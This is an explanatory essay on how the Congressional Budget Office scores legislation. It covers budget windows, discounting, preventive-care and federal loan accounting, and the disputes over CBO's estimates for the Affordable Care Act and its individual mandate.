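Some legal scholars still prefer temporary laws, because scorekeepers estimate a permanent tax cut only once, for ten years, and its cost in later decades never appears in a score. To extend a temporary cut, Congress has to vote again, and it then sees the cost of the next period. Kysar replies that this works only if the baseline keeps treating temporary laws as temporary, the scoring window stays the same length and Congress applies its pay-as-you-go rules. Fourteen years after Kysar's reply, the Senate's baseline treated the temporary 2017 tax cuts as permanent.

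Kysar therefore wants Congress to presume against temporary laws, with a weaker presumption for emergencies and experiments. A permanent tax cut would still get only a ten-year score under her approach. But she argues that legislators who care about later costs can find out about them even if the law has no expiry date, and that the others will ignore the figures anyway.

### Counting more years

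A longer window would show that the delayed program in the example saves nothing over twenty years. It would also let drafters offset a tax cut now with a tax increase decades away. For example, a bill might cut taxes by 10 a year for the next ten years and raise them by 10 a year in years 21 to 30. It would cost 100 over ten years and nothing over thirty. Under a thirty-year window, Congress could pass it as fully paid for, and a later Congress could cancel the tax increase before anyone paid it.

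Auerbach (2006), in *Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control*, sets out this trade-off. A window that is too short lets lawmakers move costs past its end. A window that is too long includes years for which current legislation is "essentially meaningless" and gives lawmakers credit for shifting burdens onto the people the budget rules are supposed to protect. In a passage Kysar quotes, he concludes that the best rule would give later years less weight than ordinary discounting does.

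Auerbach argues that a well-designed window would give lawmakers no reason to use expiry dates to get around budget limits. For example, suppose each year counts 30 percent less than the year before, with no cutoff. A permanent tax cut of 10 a year then scores as 33, and the same cut ending after five years scores as 28. Under the present ten-year sum, the same expiry date lowers the score from 100 to 50.

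Unfortunately, these weights score the delayed program as a saving of about 19, even though it adds to deficits in most years, because its costs begin only after the weights have fallen. Auerbach uses low weights for later years partly because policies announced for the future may never take effect. That seems right for an unpopular tax increase in year 21, but it is less convincing for a benefit that starts in year five, when voters have been paying for it since year one. To treat the two cases differently, scorekeepers would have to predict what future Congresses will do, which is also the difficulty with Kamin's expectations baseline.

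Another approach is to count every year and convert the total to a present value. The analyst reduces each future amount by a discount rate, *r*, for every year that passes before the payment. If the fee and the program both continue forever, the example bill has this present value:

saving = (8 − 10 / (1 + *r*)⁴) / *r*

| Discount rate | Present value of the bill |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | costs 62 |
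| 3 percent | costs 29 |
| 5.7 percent | about zero |
| 7 percent | saves 5 |

The payments are the same in every row. At a low discount rate, the permanent yearly loss outweighs the four early years of fee revenue, but at a high rate the revenue is worth more.

An analyst who discounts future costs at the interest rate on government debt when deciding whether a bill is worthwhile is still judging how much a burden on later people matters. The rate shows how much the Treasury would have to set aside today to cover a future payment. At 3 percent, $41 grows to $100 in thirty years. If the government sets aside the $41, taxpayers thirty years from now are no worse off. If it spends the money, they have to find the full $100, and the interest rate is no reason to treat that as a loss of only $41.

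The ten-year sum also contains a judgment of this kind, because it counts year ten in full and year eleven not at all. Everyone knows the cutoff in advance, and nobody has to argue over a discount rate for each bill. But the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Budget Process Reform* argues that the long term tends to be absent from budget debates, since Congress evaluates most changes to taxes and mandatory spending within ten years. Supporters of preventive care have proposed that Congress keep the ten-year figure for enforcement and ask for a separate estimate of later decades.

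### Savings that someone else pays for

A score measures the effect on the federal budget, so it can record a saving when a cost has only moved to someone else. The 2025 law cut the federal share of the cost of administering SNAP from 50 to 25 percent. American Action Forum lists this as a saving of $24.7 billion. If the states keep running the program as before, they will have to pay that amount. The law also requires states to contribute to SNAP from 2028, which saves the federal government another $40.8 billion.

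The same thing can happen to private citizens. In the same list, the law's changes to student loan repayment save the federal government $270.5 billion over ten years. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* projects that borrowers in the law's new income-based plan will pay more on average than they would have under the plans it replaced. The score counts their extra payments as savings but doesn't subtract the borrowers' loss.

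A score also leaves out nonmonetary benefits. American Action Forum's *Primer* (2023) on preventive health bills points out that scores don't measure added years of life, avoided pain and disability, or quality of life. A longer life can even make the score worse, because someone who avoids a fatal heart attack at 60 goes on to collect Social Security and Medicare, which count as federal spending.

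### Preventive care

A score often understates the benefits of prevention because it leaves out savings that come after the ten-year budget window and savings to anyone other than the federal government. Suppose a screening program costs the federal government $5 million this year and prevents $12 million in hospital bills in year fifteen. The federal government would have paid $4 million of that, and states, private insurers and patients the other $8 million.

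| What the estimate includes | Result |
|---|---|
| Federal budget, ten years | costs 5 |
| Federal budget, thirty years | costs 1 |
| All payers, ten years | costs 5 |
| All payers, thirty years | saves 7 |

The program saves money only when the estimate includes both the later years and the other payers. Even the last row leaves out the value to patients of staying healthy. Not every preventive program would save this much, because many people must be screened to prevent one case of illness.

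Supporters of prevention have focused on the ten-year budget window. The American Medical Association's *Extend the federal budget window to boost preventive health* argues that the financial benefits may not appear within that time. Representative Diana DeGette first proposed a change in 2009. The current version, the *Preventive Health Savings Act* (2025), would let CBO also look at the two decades after that window. The chair and senior minority member of a chamber's Budget Committee would have to request the analysis jointly with their counterparts on the committee responsible for the bill, so neither party could order it alone.

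The House passed the bill by 401 votes to 0 on November 19, 2026, according to Project Euthyna's *House votes 401-0 to let CBO count long-term savings* (2026), a report on a civic website. The bill then went to the Senate, where a bipartisan group had introduced a companion bill a year earlier. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

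During the House debate, Representative Scott Peters compared the current approach to a family that saves $5,000 by not repairing its roof and ignores the cost of the next storm. Jodey Arrington, the chairman of the House Budget Committee, called the ten-year window "arbitrary". But the bill would keep that window for enforcement and add a supplementary long-term estimate, which no one could use to show that legislation complies with budget rules. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, said this restriction proved the bill was not a gimmick, because projected savings could not pay for new spending today.

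This restriction probably helps explain the unanimous vote. It may also mean that the estimates have as little influence as CBO's early figures on state and local costs did.

The proposed text is also one-sided. CBO would have to publish a long-term figure if it found that a bill would reduce net federal spending in the later decades, but not if spending would rise. A reader who saw only the published estimates could conclude that prevention saves money more often than it does. The estimates would still cover only the federal budget. In the example above, CBO would find a federal saving of 4 in the later decades, less than the 5 spent at the start, and would leave out the 8 saved by everyone else.

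### Federal loans: a gain or a loss?

Congress has already stopped adding up yearly cash payments for federal loans. Under cash accounting, a thirty-year loan would look like a large expense when the government paid out the money, and most of the repayments would arrive after the window. The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 instead has the budget record a loan's lifetime cost as a present value in the year the government makes the loan. The act specifies interest rates on Treasury securities as the discount rates for this calculation.

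Suppose the government lends $100 for one year and expects to get back $104 on average, after allowing for defaults. If the Treasury rate is 3 percent, the repayment is worth 104 / 1.03, or about $101 today, and the loan shows a gain of about $1. A private lender might require an expected return of 7 percent for the same loan. At that rate, the repayment is worth 104 / 1.07, or about $97, and the loan shows a loss of about $3.

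The private lender wants a higher return because of market risk, the risk that comes from the economy as a whole. Borrowers default more often in recessions, when lenders have other losses and money is hardest to replace. An investor will accept a lower expected return on a Treasury security to avoid this risk. The fair-value and Treasury-rate methods use the same projected repayments and defaults, but only the fair-value method includes the price of market risk.

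CBO applied both to the $1.9 trillion in loans and loan guarantees that it expects the government to issue in 2027:

| Loans and guarantees | At Treasury rates | At fair value |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee mortgage-backed securities | saves $12.5 billion | costs $3.9 billion |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development | saves $8.7 billion | costs $8.1 billion |
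| Student loans | costs $3.6 billion | costs $13.7 billion |
| All programs | saves $15.3 billion | costs $51.9 billion |

The estimates for 2026 in CBO's *Federal Credit Programs* (2026) showed almost the same contrast, with a saving of $12.5 billion at Treasury rates and a cost of $52.6 billion at fair value. Of the 94 programs in the 2027 report, 55 have a zero or negative cost at Treasury rates, and 30 of those cost money at fair value. The result does not depend on a very precise estimate of the risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. When CBO raised or lowered that premium by 10 percent, the fair-value cost of housing and real estate loans ranged from $15.6 billion to $22.8 billion, while at Treasury rates the same loans save $19.2 billion.

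CBO considers fair value the more comprehensive measure and says it helps lawmakers understand the advantages and drawbacks of policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* reports the main argument of fair value's supporters, that the cost of federal credit should reflect market risk. They have a good point, because the risk does not disappear when taxpayers take it on. Taxpayers cover the losses and will often have to do so during a recession.

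The case for Treasury rates is that the government never actually pays the risk premium. If the projected repayments are right on average, the loans in the example will reduce federal debt over many years, as estimated using Treasury rates. A fair-value score would show a cost that never appears in the government's accounts. Treasury rates are therefore the right choice for estimating a program's effect on federal debt, but there is reason to prefer fair value when deciding whether taxpayers are getting a good deal.

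The loan figures also depend on what counts as part of the federal budget. CBO counts the guarantees of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as government commitments because the two companies are in federal conservatorship. The administration disagrees and accounts for them differently. These guarantees make up $1.0 trillion of CBO's $1.9 trillion total.

### The case for a narrow score

Congress created the score to enforce limits on its own spending and borrowing, which is a reason to leave out lives and private costs. Enforcing a limit through a point of order requires a figure in the same units as the limit. If Congress could offset $50 billion in added deficits with $60 billion in claimed health benefits, the government would still have to borrow the $50 billion, and the limit would no longer restrain borrowing.

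A narrow scope also leaves analysts with less discretion. To include the benefits of a cancer screening bill, CBO would have to put a dollar value on a year of life and decide whether a year at 80 is worth as much as a year at 30. Joyce's worry about cost-benefit analysis applies here, since each choice would affect which bills looked worthwhile. Federal spending is easier to check because the Treasury keeps accounts of it, although no account shows what spending would have been without the bill.

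In *The Congressional Budget Office and the Demand for Pseudoscience*, Kling (2017) distinguishes a bill's effect on the budget from its effect on the problem it is meant to solve. Kling, an economist who worked at CBO as a research assistant in 1975, thinks the agency has special skill only in estimating budget effects. He considers experts in universities, businesses and think tanks at least as qualified to say whether a policy will create jobs or extend insurance coverage, and he wants Congress to hear from several who disagree with one another.

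These arguments justify keeping other effects out of the total that Congress enforces, but not describing that total as a bill's cost to the country. When a law moves the cost of running SNAP to the states, "saves the federal government $24.7 billion" is accurate, but "saves $24.7 billion" is misleading. CBO can report the other effects separately, in their own units, as it did when it estimated how many people would lose insurance under the 2025 law.

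Kling recognizes that his division is hard to maintain within an estimate. To find the federal cost of a farm subsidy, CBO has to predict how many farmers will benefit from it. He wants readers to treat such a prediction as "a disputable conjecture, not as a fact", even when it appears in a score.

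## What did the fights over the Affordable Care Act estimates turn on?

The day before the House passed the Affordable Care Act, CBO (2010) told Speaker Nancy Pelosi that the act and a companion reconciliation bill would reduce federal deficits by $143 billion from 2010 to 2019. CBO also projected that by 2019 the legislation would lower the number of people under 65 without health insurance by about 32 million, leaving 23 million uninsured. Politicians argued about CBO's estimates of this law for most of the next decade, often over something other than whether a forecast was accurate.

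From 2014, the act required most residents to have insurance or pay a penalty, a rule called the individual mandate. It expanded Medicaid, which the federal government and the states run together for people with low incomes. It also subsidized private policies sold on new marketplaces. To pay for this, Congress raised taxes and slowed the growth of payments in Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65.

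| Part of the legislation | Effect on deficits, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|
| Extending coverage, after penalties and related taxes | +$788 billion |
| Other changes in spending, mainly lower Medicare payments | −$511 billion |
| Other changes in revenue | −$420 billion |
| Total | −$143 billion |

The saving was a small difference between large numbers, and it would have disappeared if coverage had cost 20 percent more than CBO expected and nothing else had changed. PBS reported that Democratic leaders had spent the final week going back and forth with CBO to reach their target for deficit reduction.

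Some of the saving came from student loans rather than health care. The companion bill ended federal guarantees for private student loans and replaced them with direct federal loans. CBO estimated that this would save $61 billion, discounting at Treasury rates, and mentioned fair value as an alternative. More than half of that money went to Pell Grants. After smaller items, the education provisions contributed $19 billion to the total saving.

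### Ten years of savings, six years of benefits

The subsidies and the Medicaid expansion began in 2014, but many of the taxes and Medicare cuts began earlier. CBO's yearly figures put the cost of the coverage provisions at $29 billion for the first four years and about $760 billion for the last six. Critics said this timing made the law look cheaper than it was. The Heritage Foundation's *Mandates and Taxes Re-Burden Health Insurance Markets* argued that federal debt would rise sharply once the subsidies started. Its own simulation, which included effects on the economy, projected that debt would be $755 billion higher by the end of the decade.

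The critics were right that most of the ten-year saving came from the early years. CBO expected $130 billion of the $143 billion by 2015, while enrollment was still growing, and only $13 billion over the next four years combined.

But those four years still showed a saving. In the earlier example of a fee that starts before its program, every year after the program starts loses money. CBO expected the opposite here, because by 2019 the Medicare savings would be growing faster than the cost of coverage. It roughly estimated that the legislation would reduce deficits in the 2020s by an amount in a broad range around half a percent of GDP.

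The delayed start caused more confusion as the budget window moved forward. In 2010 the gross cost of the coverage provisions was $938 billion over ten years. In CBO's *Updated Estimates of the Effects of the Insurance Coverage Provisions* (2014), the figure was $1,839 billion. The first window had six years of full benefits and the second had ten. When commentators said in 2012 that the estimates had changed significantly, CBO (2012) answered that the projections for any given year had barely moved. By April 2014 they had fallen:

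| Year | Net cost of coverage, estimated in March 2010 | Estimated in April 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $49 billion | $36 billion |
| 2016 | $132 billion | $123 billion |
| 2018 | $164 billion | $143 billion |
| 2019 | $172 billion | $144 billion |

So the ten-year totals made it look as if the cost had almost doubled, even though a comparison of the same years showed that it had dropped.

### Premiums now, benefits later

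The act also created a voluntary long-term care insurance program called CLASS. Participants had to pay premiums for five years before they could claim benefits, so the program would bring in money for most of the budget window and pay out little. CBO estimated that it would reduce deficits by $70 billion through 2019, nearly half of the legislation's estimated savings of $143 billion.

Nobody disputed that the premiums would arrive before the benefits. Critics objected that each premium created an obligation to pay for someone's care later, and that the score included the premium but not the obligation. Congress already counted federal loans at their lifetime cost, but it had no such rule for long-term care insurance. Under a lifetime measure, the program would have shown roughly no savings, because it was designed so that premiums would cover the benefits.

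About half of the official saving had depended on CLASS, which never started or collected any premiums. The Obama administration concluded that it could not implement the program, and Congress repealed it in January 2013. In its 2012 statement, CBO named CLASS as the only significant provision whose estimate had changed a lot since the law passed.

### Savings that a later Congress might undo

CBO itself raised the best-known doubt about the Medicare savings, warning in its letter that the legislation included policies that "might be difficult to sustain over a long period of time". Payment rates for many hospitals and other providers would rise more slowly than inflation, on the theory that providers would keep getting more productive. A new board would recommend further cuts if Medicare spending grew too fast. Spending per patient, after inflation, would have to grow much more slowly than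 it had in the previous two decades. CBO said it was unclear whether such slow growth was achievable, and whether it would come from greater efficiency or worse care.

The score assumed that Congress would keep these policies, because CBO estimates a bill as written. If a later Congress reversed one of them, CBO would count the cost against that Congress's bill. Critics who expected a reversal were predicting what politicians would do, which CBO had declined to do. The critics were partly right. Congress abolished the board in 2018, before it had any members, and in 2019 it repealed a tax on expensive insurance plans before anyone had paid it. The slower payment updates have remained in place.

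A related dispute concerned Medicare's payments to physicians, which were about to fall by 21 percent under an older formula. Congress had repeatedly prevented such cuts, but the health legislation did not change the formula. Representative Paul Ryan asked what would happen if Congress also passed a separate bill to raise those payments. CBO replied that the health legislation and the separate bill together would add $59 billion to deficits.

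Both numbers were correct, but Ryan's did not measure what the health legislation would cost. Congress would have faced the same pressure to pay doctors more if it had rejected the legislation, so most of that expense should be counted with or without it. Ryan had a better case if his point was that Congress had spent its Medicare savings on new coverage when it already knew that higher payments to doctors were coming.

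### When does a private premium become federal spending?

In 1994 CBO decided that President Clinton's health plan would turn much of private insurance into a government activity, so the plan's premiums belonged in the federal budget. The decision helped opponents portray the plan as a vast expansion of government. In 2009 congressional leaders asked CBO early on how it would make that decision for new proposals. CBO answered in May with a general test based on whether the federal government would tightly control insurance or leave buyers and sellers real choice about types, prices and companies.

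That December, a proposal to require insurers to have a medical loss ratio of at least 90 percent came close to the line. The ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on care rather than on administration and profit. According to ThinkProgress, Senator Jay Rockefeller had inserted the minimum during negotiations over a replacement for a government-run insurance plan. Insurers below it would have to pay rebates to their customers.

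CBO's *Budgetary Treatment of Proposals to Regulate Medical Loss Ratios*, a note of December 13, based its conclusion on the choices insurers would have under a minimum ratio. An insurer below the minimum could cut its profits or its efforts to manage care, pay the rebates, or leave the market. If it raised premiums to cover the rebates, it would have to rebate the increase too. If the minimum affected most insurers, customers would have fewer companies and policies to choose from. CBO concluded that a 90 percent minimum, combined with the mandate and the other rules in the bill, would make insurance "an essentially governmental program", and that it would record all payments for the affected policies in the federal budget.

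CBO admitted it was hard to choose an exact threshold because loss ratios fall along a continuum. But it said that levels of 80 percent for individuals and small groups and 85 percent for large groups would keep insurance out of the budget.

A week later, Senate leaders settled on exactly those levels. Majority Leader Harry Reid had started at 75 to 80 percent, raised the minimum to 90, and then amended the bill to require 80 and 85 (Appel 2009, *How Has The Bill Changed?*). Opposition from insurers might explain why Reid retreated from 90 percent, but not why he stopped at the two highest figures CBO had approved. On the day of the note, Donald Marron, a former acting director of CBO, had predicted that Senate leaders would work hard to stay on the right side of the line (Marron 2009, *When Do Regulations Turn Private Insurance into Government Insurance?*).

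A family might pay a $10,000 premium to an insurer that spends $8,500 on care. Under an 85 percent minimum, the insurer owes no rebate and the premium counts as private. Under a 90 percent minimum, the insurer owes the family $500, and CBO would have counted the whole $10,000 in the federal budget. The deficit would hardly change, because the premium would count as money coming in and the care as money going out. But reported federal spending would be far higher, which the bill's sponsors wanted to avoid.

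In The Atlantic's *Michael Cannon Explains it All to You* (2009), Michael Cannon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accused the bill's sponsors of hiding "more than half the cost" by writing it so that mandatory premiums stayed off the budget. He was right that the government can impose a cost by ordering people to pay a private company. But many families and employers had already been buying insurance voluntarily, and the bill did not create that cost. A fair count of what the mandate cost would include only what people paid because of it, and neither counting the mandatory premiums in the budget nor leaving them out produces that number.

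CBO did publish one broader measure, the sum of federal spending on health programs and the value of tax breaks for health care, and estimated that the legislation would increase it by about $390 billion over ten years. One could therefore accurately say both that the law reduced the deficit and that it greatly enlarged the government's role in paying for health care.

### How the projections compared with what happened

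The Supreme Court complicated any comparison in 2012 by letting states refuse the Medicaid expansion. CBO had assumed that every state would take part, but 19 had not by 2017. In its evaluation, CBO therefore tested two sets of projections, the originals from March 2010 and a revised set from May 2013, after the ruling but before the main benefits began. The spending figures cover marketplace subsidies and Medicaid for people the act made newly eligible.

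| Projection | March 2010 | May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, 2014 and 2015 combined | 14 percent too high | 14 percent too low |
| Spending, 2016 | 43 percent too high | 29 percent too high |
| Share of people under 65 with insurance in 2016 (actual: 90 percent) | 92 percent | 89 percent |

The ruling cannot explain most of the 2016 spending error, because an estimate that included it was still 29 percent too high. CBO attributed the errors mainly to the economy and to how people and employers responded, and less to courts and later changes in policy.

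The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), which supported the law, adjusted for the ruling differently. CBO originally projected that 7.6 percent of people under 65 would be uninsured in 2016. CBPP added to the uninsured the 4 to 5 million people who would have gained coverage if every state had expanded Medicaid, which raised the projection to 9.4 percent. The actual rate was 10.4 percent, down from over 18 percent in 2010. The adjusted projection was therefore slightly too optimistic about coverage, while CBO's 2013 projection was slightly too pessimistic.

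The marketplace projections were much worse. In 2010 CBO expected 21 million people to buy marketplace insurance in 2016. In April 2014, after the marketplaces had opened, it raised that to 24 million. The actual number was about 10 million. CBPP gives two reasons. CBO expected some employers to stop offering insurance and send several million people to the marketplaces, but that did not happen. It also underestimated how many people would keep policies they had bought elsewhere. Many of the people missing from the marketplaces therefore had other insurance, so CBO's projection of the number of uninsured was still nearly right.

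Sherry Glied of New York University and colleagues found that CBO had overestimated marketplace enrollment for the first year of full coverage by 30 percent and underestimated Medicaid enrollment by about 14 percent. They still judged CBO's projections "reasonably accurate" after comparing them with those of four other forecasters, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *How Did the CBO Do in Forecasting the ACA's Impact?* (2015). CBO's own evaluation is less favorable for 2016, when its estimate was about as far off as the average of the others.

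Nobody can check the $143 billion, because most of the savings came from changes to Medicare and the tax code, and no data show what Medicare spending and tax revenue would have been without the act. CBO said in 2014 that it could no longer isolate the effects of those changes. Analysts can still count subsidies and enrollees, because those parts of the law were new.

### How much did the mandate matter?

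In October 2009 CBO called judgments about a mandate's effect "fraught with uncertainty". It had evidence from Massachusetts and Hawaii, which had their own insurance mandates, and from rules on seat belts, car insurance and income tax. A working paper by David Auerbach, Holtzblatt and colleagues set out the framework, which combined research on what people will pay for insurance with research on why they pay taxes and how social norms affect them.

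A simplified version shows why the answer was so uncertain. Someone buys insurance if

value of the policy + penalty avoided + nonfinancial push > price after subsidy

Suppose an insurance policy costs a healthy person $2,000 after subsidies and the penalty for going without is $695. Someone who thinks the policy is worth $1,500 will buy it because of the penalty alone. Someone who thinks it is worth $1,000 will buy it only if nonfinancial motives, such as a habit of obeying the law and a belief that one ought to be insured, add more than $305. CBO also thought that people respond more strongly to a penalty than to a subsidy of the same size. Economists can look up the penalty and the price, but they have little direct evidence on the strength of the nonfinancial motives.

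CBO believed that the mandate strongly encouraged people to buy insurance, but that this effect depended on the penalty. It expected that removing only the penalty would have almost the same result as repealing the mandate, because few people would buy insurance solely to comply with the law.

Eliminating the mandate would also raise premiums. Healthy people would drop their coverage first, so those who stayed would cost more on average to insure. Insurers would then charge more, and some of the remaining customers would leave too. CBO estimated in *Effects of Eliminating the Individual Mandate to Obtain Health Insurance* (2010) that this would raise premiums for new individual policies by 15 to 20 percent.

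| Date of estimate | More people uninsured without the mandate | Reduction in deficits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | 16 million in 2019 | $252 billion, 2011–2020 |
| December 2016 | 16 million in 2026 | $416 billion, 2018–2026 |
| November 2017 | 13 million in 2027 | $338 billion, 2018–2027 |

Deficits fall in each row because the government does not subsidize people who go without insurance. The table's last row comes from *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate* (2017), in which CBO estimated that ending the mandate would save $185 billion on marketplace subsidies and $179 billion on Medicaid, and lose $43 billion in penalties from the uninsured.

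Most surprisingly, CBO expected about 5 million fewer people in Medicaid by 2027, although Medicaid is free or nearly free for most people who qualify. A penalty can still raise enrollment if it prompts people to apply and they learn that they are eligible. About half of the saving depended on this indirect effect.

### The same assumption in two Republican bills

In 2017 the mandate estimate first hurt Republicans and then helped them. CBO estimated that one version of the House bill to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act would leave 24 million more people uninsured within a decade. It expected 14 million of them in the first year, before the bill's spending cuts took effect, mostly because the penalty would end. For the version that the House passed, CBO estimated that 23 million more people would be uninsured and deficits would fall by $119 billion.

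So the penalty probably accounted for more than half of the 24 million, the best-known number in the debate. CBO's separate estimate for ending the mandate alone was 16 million, which is two-thirds of that number, but the exact share can't be determined because the effects overlap. If a bill also cuts subsidies and Medicaid, fewer people remain for the mandate to keep insured.

After the repeal bills failed, Republicans turned to the 2017 tax law. CBO's estimate of a large response to the mandate now helped them, because it meant that setting the penalty to zero would save $338 billion, which could pay for tax cuts. The Washington Examiner's *Government report reveals CBO was scandalously off in Obamacare estimates*, a severe criticism of CBO, points out that CBO's estimates both damaged the repeal effort and made the tax law easier to pass. That makes partisan bias an unlikely explanation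 for the error.

By then CBO had reason to think the estimate was too high. In September 2017 Minicozzi, who ran the unit that modeled health insurance, had presented new evidence to CBO's health advisers in *Modeling the Effect of the Individual Mandate on Health Insurance Coverage*. In November CBO said its revised method would probably show smaller effects on both coverage and the budget, but the work was unfinished. Because Congress was considering changes to the mandate in a reconciliation bill, CBO published the estimate without major changes to its method and promised to revise it later.

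There is a reasonable argument for waiting. CBO normally keeps its baseline fixed through a round of legislation so that it treats all proposals alike, and Republicans could have complained if it had estimated a large effect for the mandate when they wanted to repeal the act and a smaller one when they wanted to cut taxes. But CBO also says that it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and in this case it published a headline figure of $338 billion while saying in the text that the middle was probably lower.

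In 2018, Inside Health Policy reported that CBO had reduced its estimate of the effect on coverage by a third, which would lower the figure from 13 million to just under 9 million. American Action Forum's *CBO Returns to the Individual Mandate Fray* treated an increase of 5 million uninsured people by 2027 as CBO's new estimate for the mandate. But that figure was the change in CBO's whole projection since the previous September, which also reflected other revisions. In May 2019, CBO estimated that ending the penalty would leave 7 million more people uninsured by 2021, down from its November 2017 estimate of 12 million for the same year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Federal Subsidies for Insured People Under Age 65 Will Total $737 Billion* (2019).

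### After the penalty ended

The penalty fell to zero in 2019, and the marketplaces did not collapse. On the federal marketplace, 8.4 million people signed up for that year, compared with 8.7 million for the year before. The market held up, as CBO had expected in November 2017, when it estimated that the market for individual policies would remain stable almost everywhere. The sign-ups are an incomplete test, because most marketplace customers receive subsidies that protect them from higher premiums. The people most likely to leave were healthy and paid full price, and many of them bought their insurance outside the marketplaces.

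Government actuaries who work on Medicare and Medicaid estimated that ending the penalty would leave 2.5 million more people uninsured in 2019, and that the effect would shrink afterwards. The Washington Examiner took this as proof of CBO's error. But the actuaries' figure was a projection as well, and for 2019 the two are not very far apart:

| Change in coverage in 2019 | CBO, November 2017 | Actuaries |
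|---|---|---|
| Policies that people buy themselves | −3 million | −1.5 million |
| Insurance from employers | less than −0.5 million | −1.0 million |
| Medicaid | −1 million | no effect |
| Total | −4 million | −2.5 million |

CBO and the actuaries disagreed mainly about later years, when CBO expected the effect to triple and the actuaries expected it to fade. Much of the disagreement was over Medicaid.

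Later data support the smaller estimates but don't settle the matter. CBO (2023) estimated that 7.2 percent of the population had no insurance in 2023, a record low, four years after the penalty ended. By then Congress had increased the marketplace subsidies and had paid states to keep people on Medicaid during the pandemic. Coverage might have been higher with a penalty, but since it reached a record without one, it cannot have depended on the mandate as heavily as lawmakers believed in 2010.

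### Lost jobs, lost coverage

In its February 2014 budget outlook, CBO estimated that the act would reduce total hours worked by 1.5 to 2 percent from 2017 to 2024. The reduction in 2024 would be equivalent to about 2.5 million full-time workers. Opponents of the law said it would destroy 2.5 million jobs. The White House answered that people would be free to retire, care for their children or start a business without losing their insurance.

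CBO had said that the reduction would come almost entirely from workers choosing to work less. Its director, Douglas Elmendorf, confirmed this to the House Budget Committee the next day, and CBO soon published a Q&A saying that it would not describe the estimate as 2.5 million people losing their jobs. The opponents were wrong on the facts, because CBO was mostly describing people who could work but would choose not to, rather than people who had lost a job and couldn't find another.

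"Freer choice" was also an inaccurate summary. Suppose two people each work ten fewer hours a week. The first is 62 and had worked those hours only because the job came with insurance. The act removed that reason, and she is better off. The second would lose some of his insurance subsidy if he earned more, so the extra hours are hardly worth working. He also chooses freely, but the subsidy works like a tax on his wages. The estimate counted both people's hours in the same way. Both also pay less tax, an effect that CBO included in its 2015 estimate of the cost of repealing the act.

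Some jobs might have disappeared because of pressure on employers, as opponents argued. *New CBO Reports on Health Care Reform*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, listed that pressure among the reasons to expect somewhat lower employment under an earlier version of the legislation. Pressure on employers played only a small part in the 2014 estimate.

Three years later the parties reversed their positions on choice. The Washington Times (2017) wrote that 13 million people "would forgo coverage" if Congress ended the mandate. The medical journal site AJMC, describing the same estimate, wrote that 13 million "would lose their health insurance". CBO wrote, more neutrally, that the number of people with insurance "would decrease".

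The 13 million people in CBO's estimate included three groups. "Forgo" describes healthy people who had bought a policy only to avoid the penalty, while "lose" describes people who wanted to keep a policy but could not afford it after premiums rose by 10 percent. Neither word fits people who would qualify for free Medicaid but never apply because no penalty prompted them to look. CBO's published tables do not give the size of each group, so the estimate does not support saying that 13 million people would lose coverage or that 13 million would give it up.

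People who decline insurance can also impose costs on others. CBO expected Medicare to pay $44 billion more over ten years, mostly to hospitals that treat many uninsured or low-income patients. That is a reason to care about the 13 million even if all of them chose freely.

Anyone who called the reduced hours a free choice in 2014 should have said the same about much of the reduced coverage in 2017, and vice versa. Many politicians and commentators instead said people would "lose" jobs or coverage, depending on which effect they opposed.

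Even the count of insured people depends on a judgment about what insurance is for. CBO counts people as insured only if their policy protects them against major medical costs. Under the 2017 House bill, it expected some people to use their tax credits for policies that didn't meet this standard, and it counted them as uninsured. Someone satisfied with such a policy might disagree with that classification, but without some minimum, a plan that covered one doctor's visit would count the same as one that paid for cancer treatment.

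### What could settle each dispute

| Dispute | What kind of disagreement it was | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How many people would use the marketplaces | Forecast | Counting them |
| How many people the mandate kept insured | Forecast | Comparing coverage with and without a penalty, with subsidies unchanged |
| Whether premiums under a 90 percent minimum are federal spending | Classification | Agreeing on where the federal budget ends |
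| Whether early long-term care premiums are savings | Classification | Agreeing on whether to count the benefits owed |
| Whether fewer hours mean lost jobs, or less coverage means a loss | Description that carries a valuation | Finding out why people changed their behavior, then judging whether each reason is a harm |

Better data would have improved CBO's forecasts, and did help CBO revise them. But enrollment data could not have shown whether a private premium belongs in the budget. CBO could only choose a rule, announce it early and apply it consistently, which in 2009 gave the bill's drafters time to avoid triggering it. Disputes over wording depended partly on data and partly on judgment. A survey could show how many people stopped working because they no longer needed a job to get insurance, but readers would still have to decide whether a subsidy that discourages work harms someone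 who works less because of it.

Some of the disputes belong in more than one row. CLASS involved a classification choice about when to count benefits, but the $70 billion also depended on a forecast that the program would operate. The doubts about Medicare were a forecast that CBO was not supposed to make under its rules. The mandate estimate began as an honest forecasting error, but by November 2017 CBO knew whether it was probably too high or too low. From then on, CBO was also choosing between consistency and accuracy, while Congress was deciding how to spend the $338 billion.

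## Should a score include a bill's effect on the whole economy?

A week after the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in May 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson complained on Fox News about how CBO scores bills. "The problem is they do not use what we call dynamic scoring," he said (quoted in Reason 2025), meaning that Republicans got no credit for the growth their bill would cause. A dynamic estimate is a score that also counts how a bill's effects on the whole economy would change the budget. House rules required one for this bill, according to CBO's text in beSpacific's *H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, and the one CBO and JCT published on June 17 raised the bill's estimated cost.

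### What a conventional estimate already includes

The usual score is a conventional estimate, which includes many responses by people and firms but holds the size of the economy fixed. For example, the estimates for the individual mandate were conventional, and they depended almost entirely on how people would react to a penalty. People often call conventional estimates "static", which wrongly suggests that CBO assumes nobody reacts to a new law.

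If Congress raises the corporate tax rate, companies will borrow more and issue fewer shares, because returns on debt are taxed more lightly. A conventional estimate includes the revenue lost this way, as Lynch and Gravelle explain, but not the revenue lost if companies also invest less and the economy produces less.

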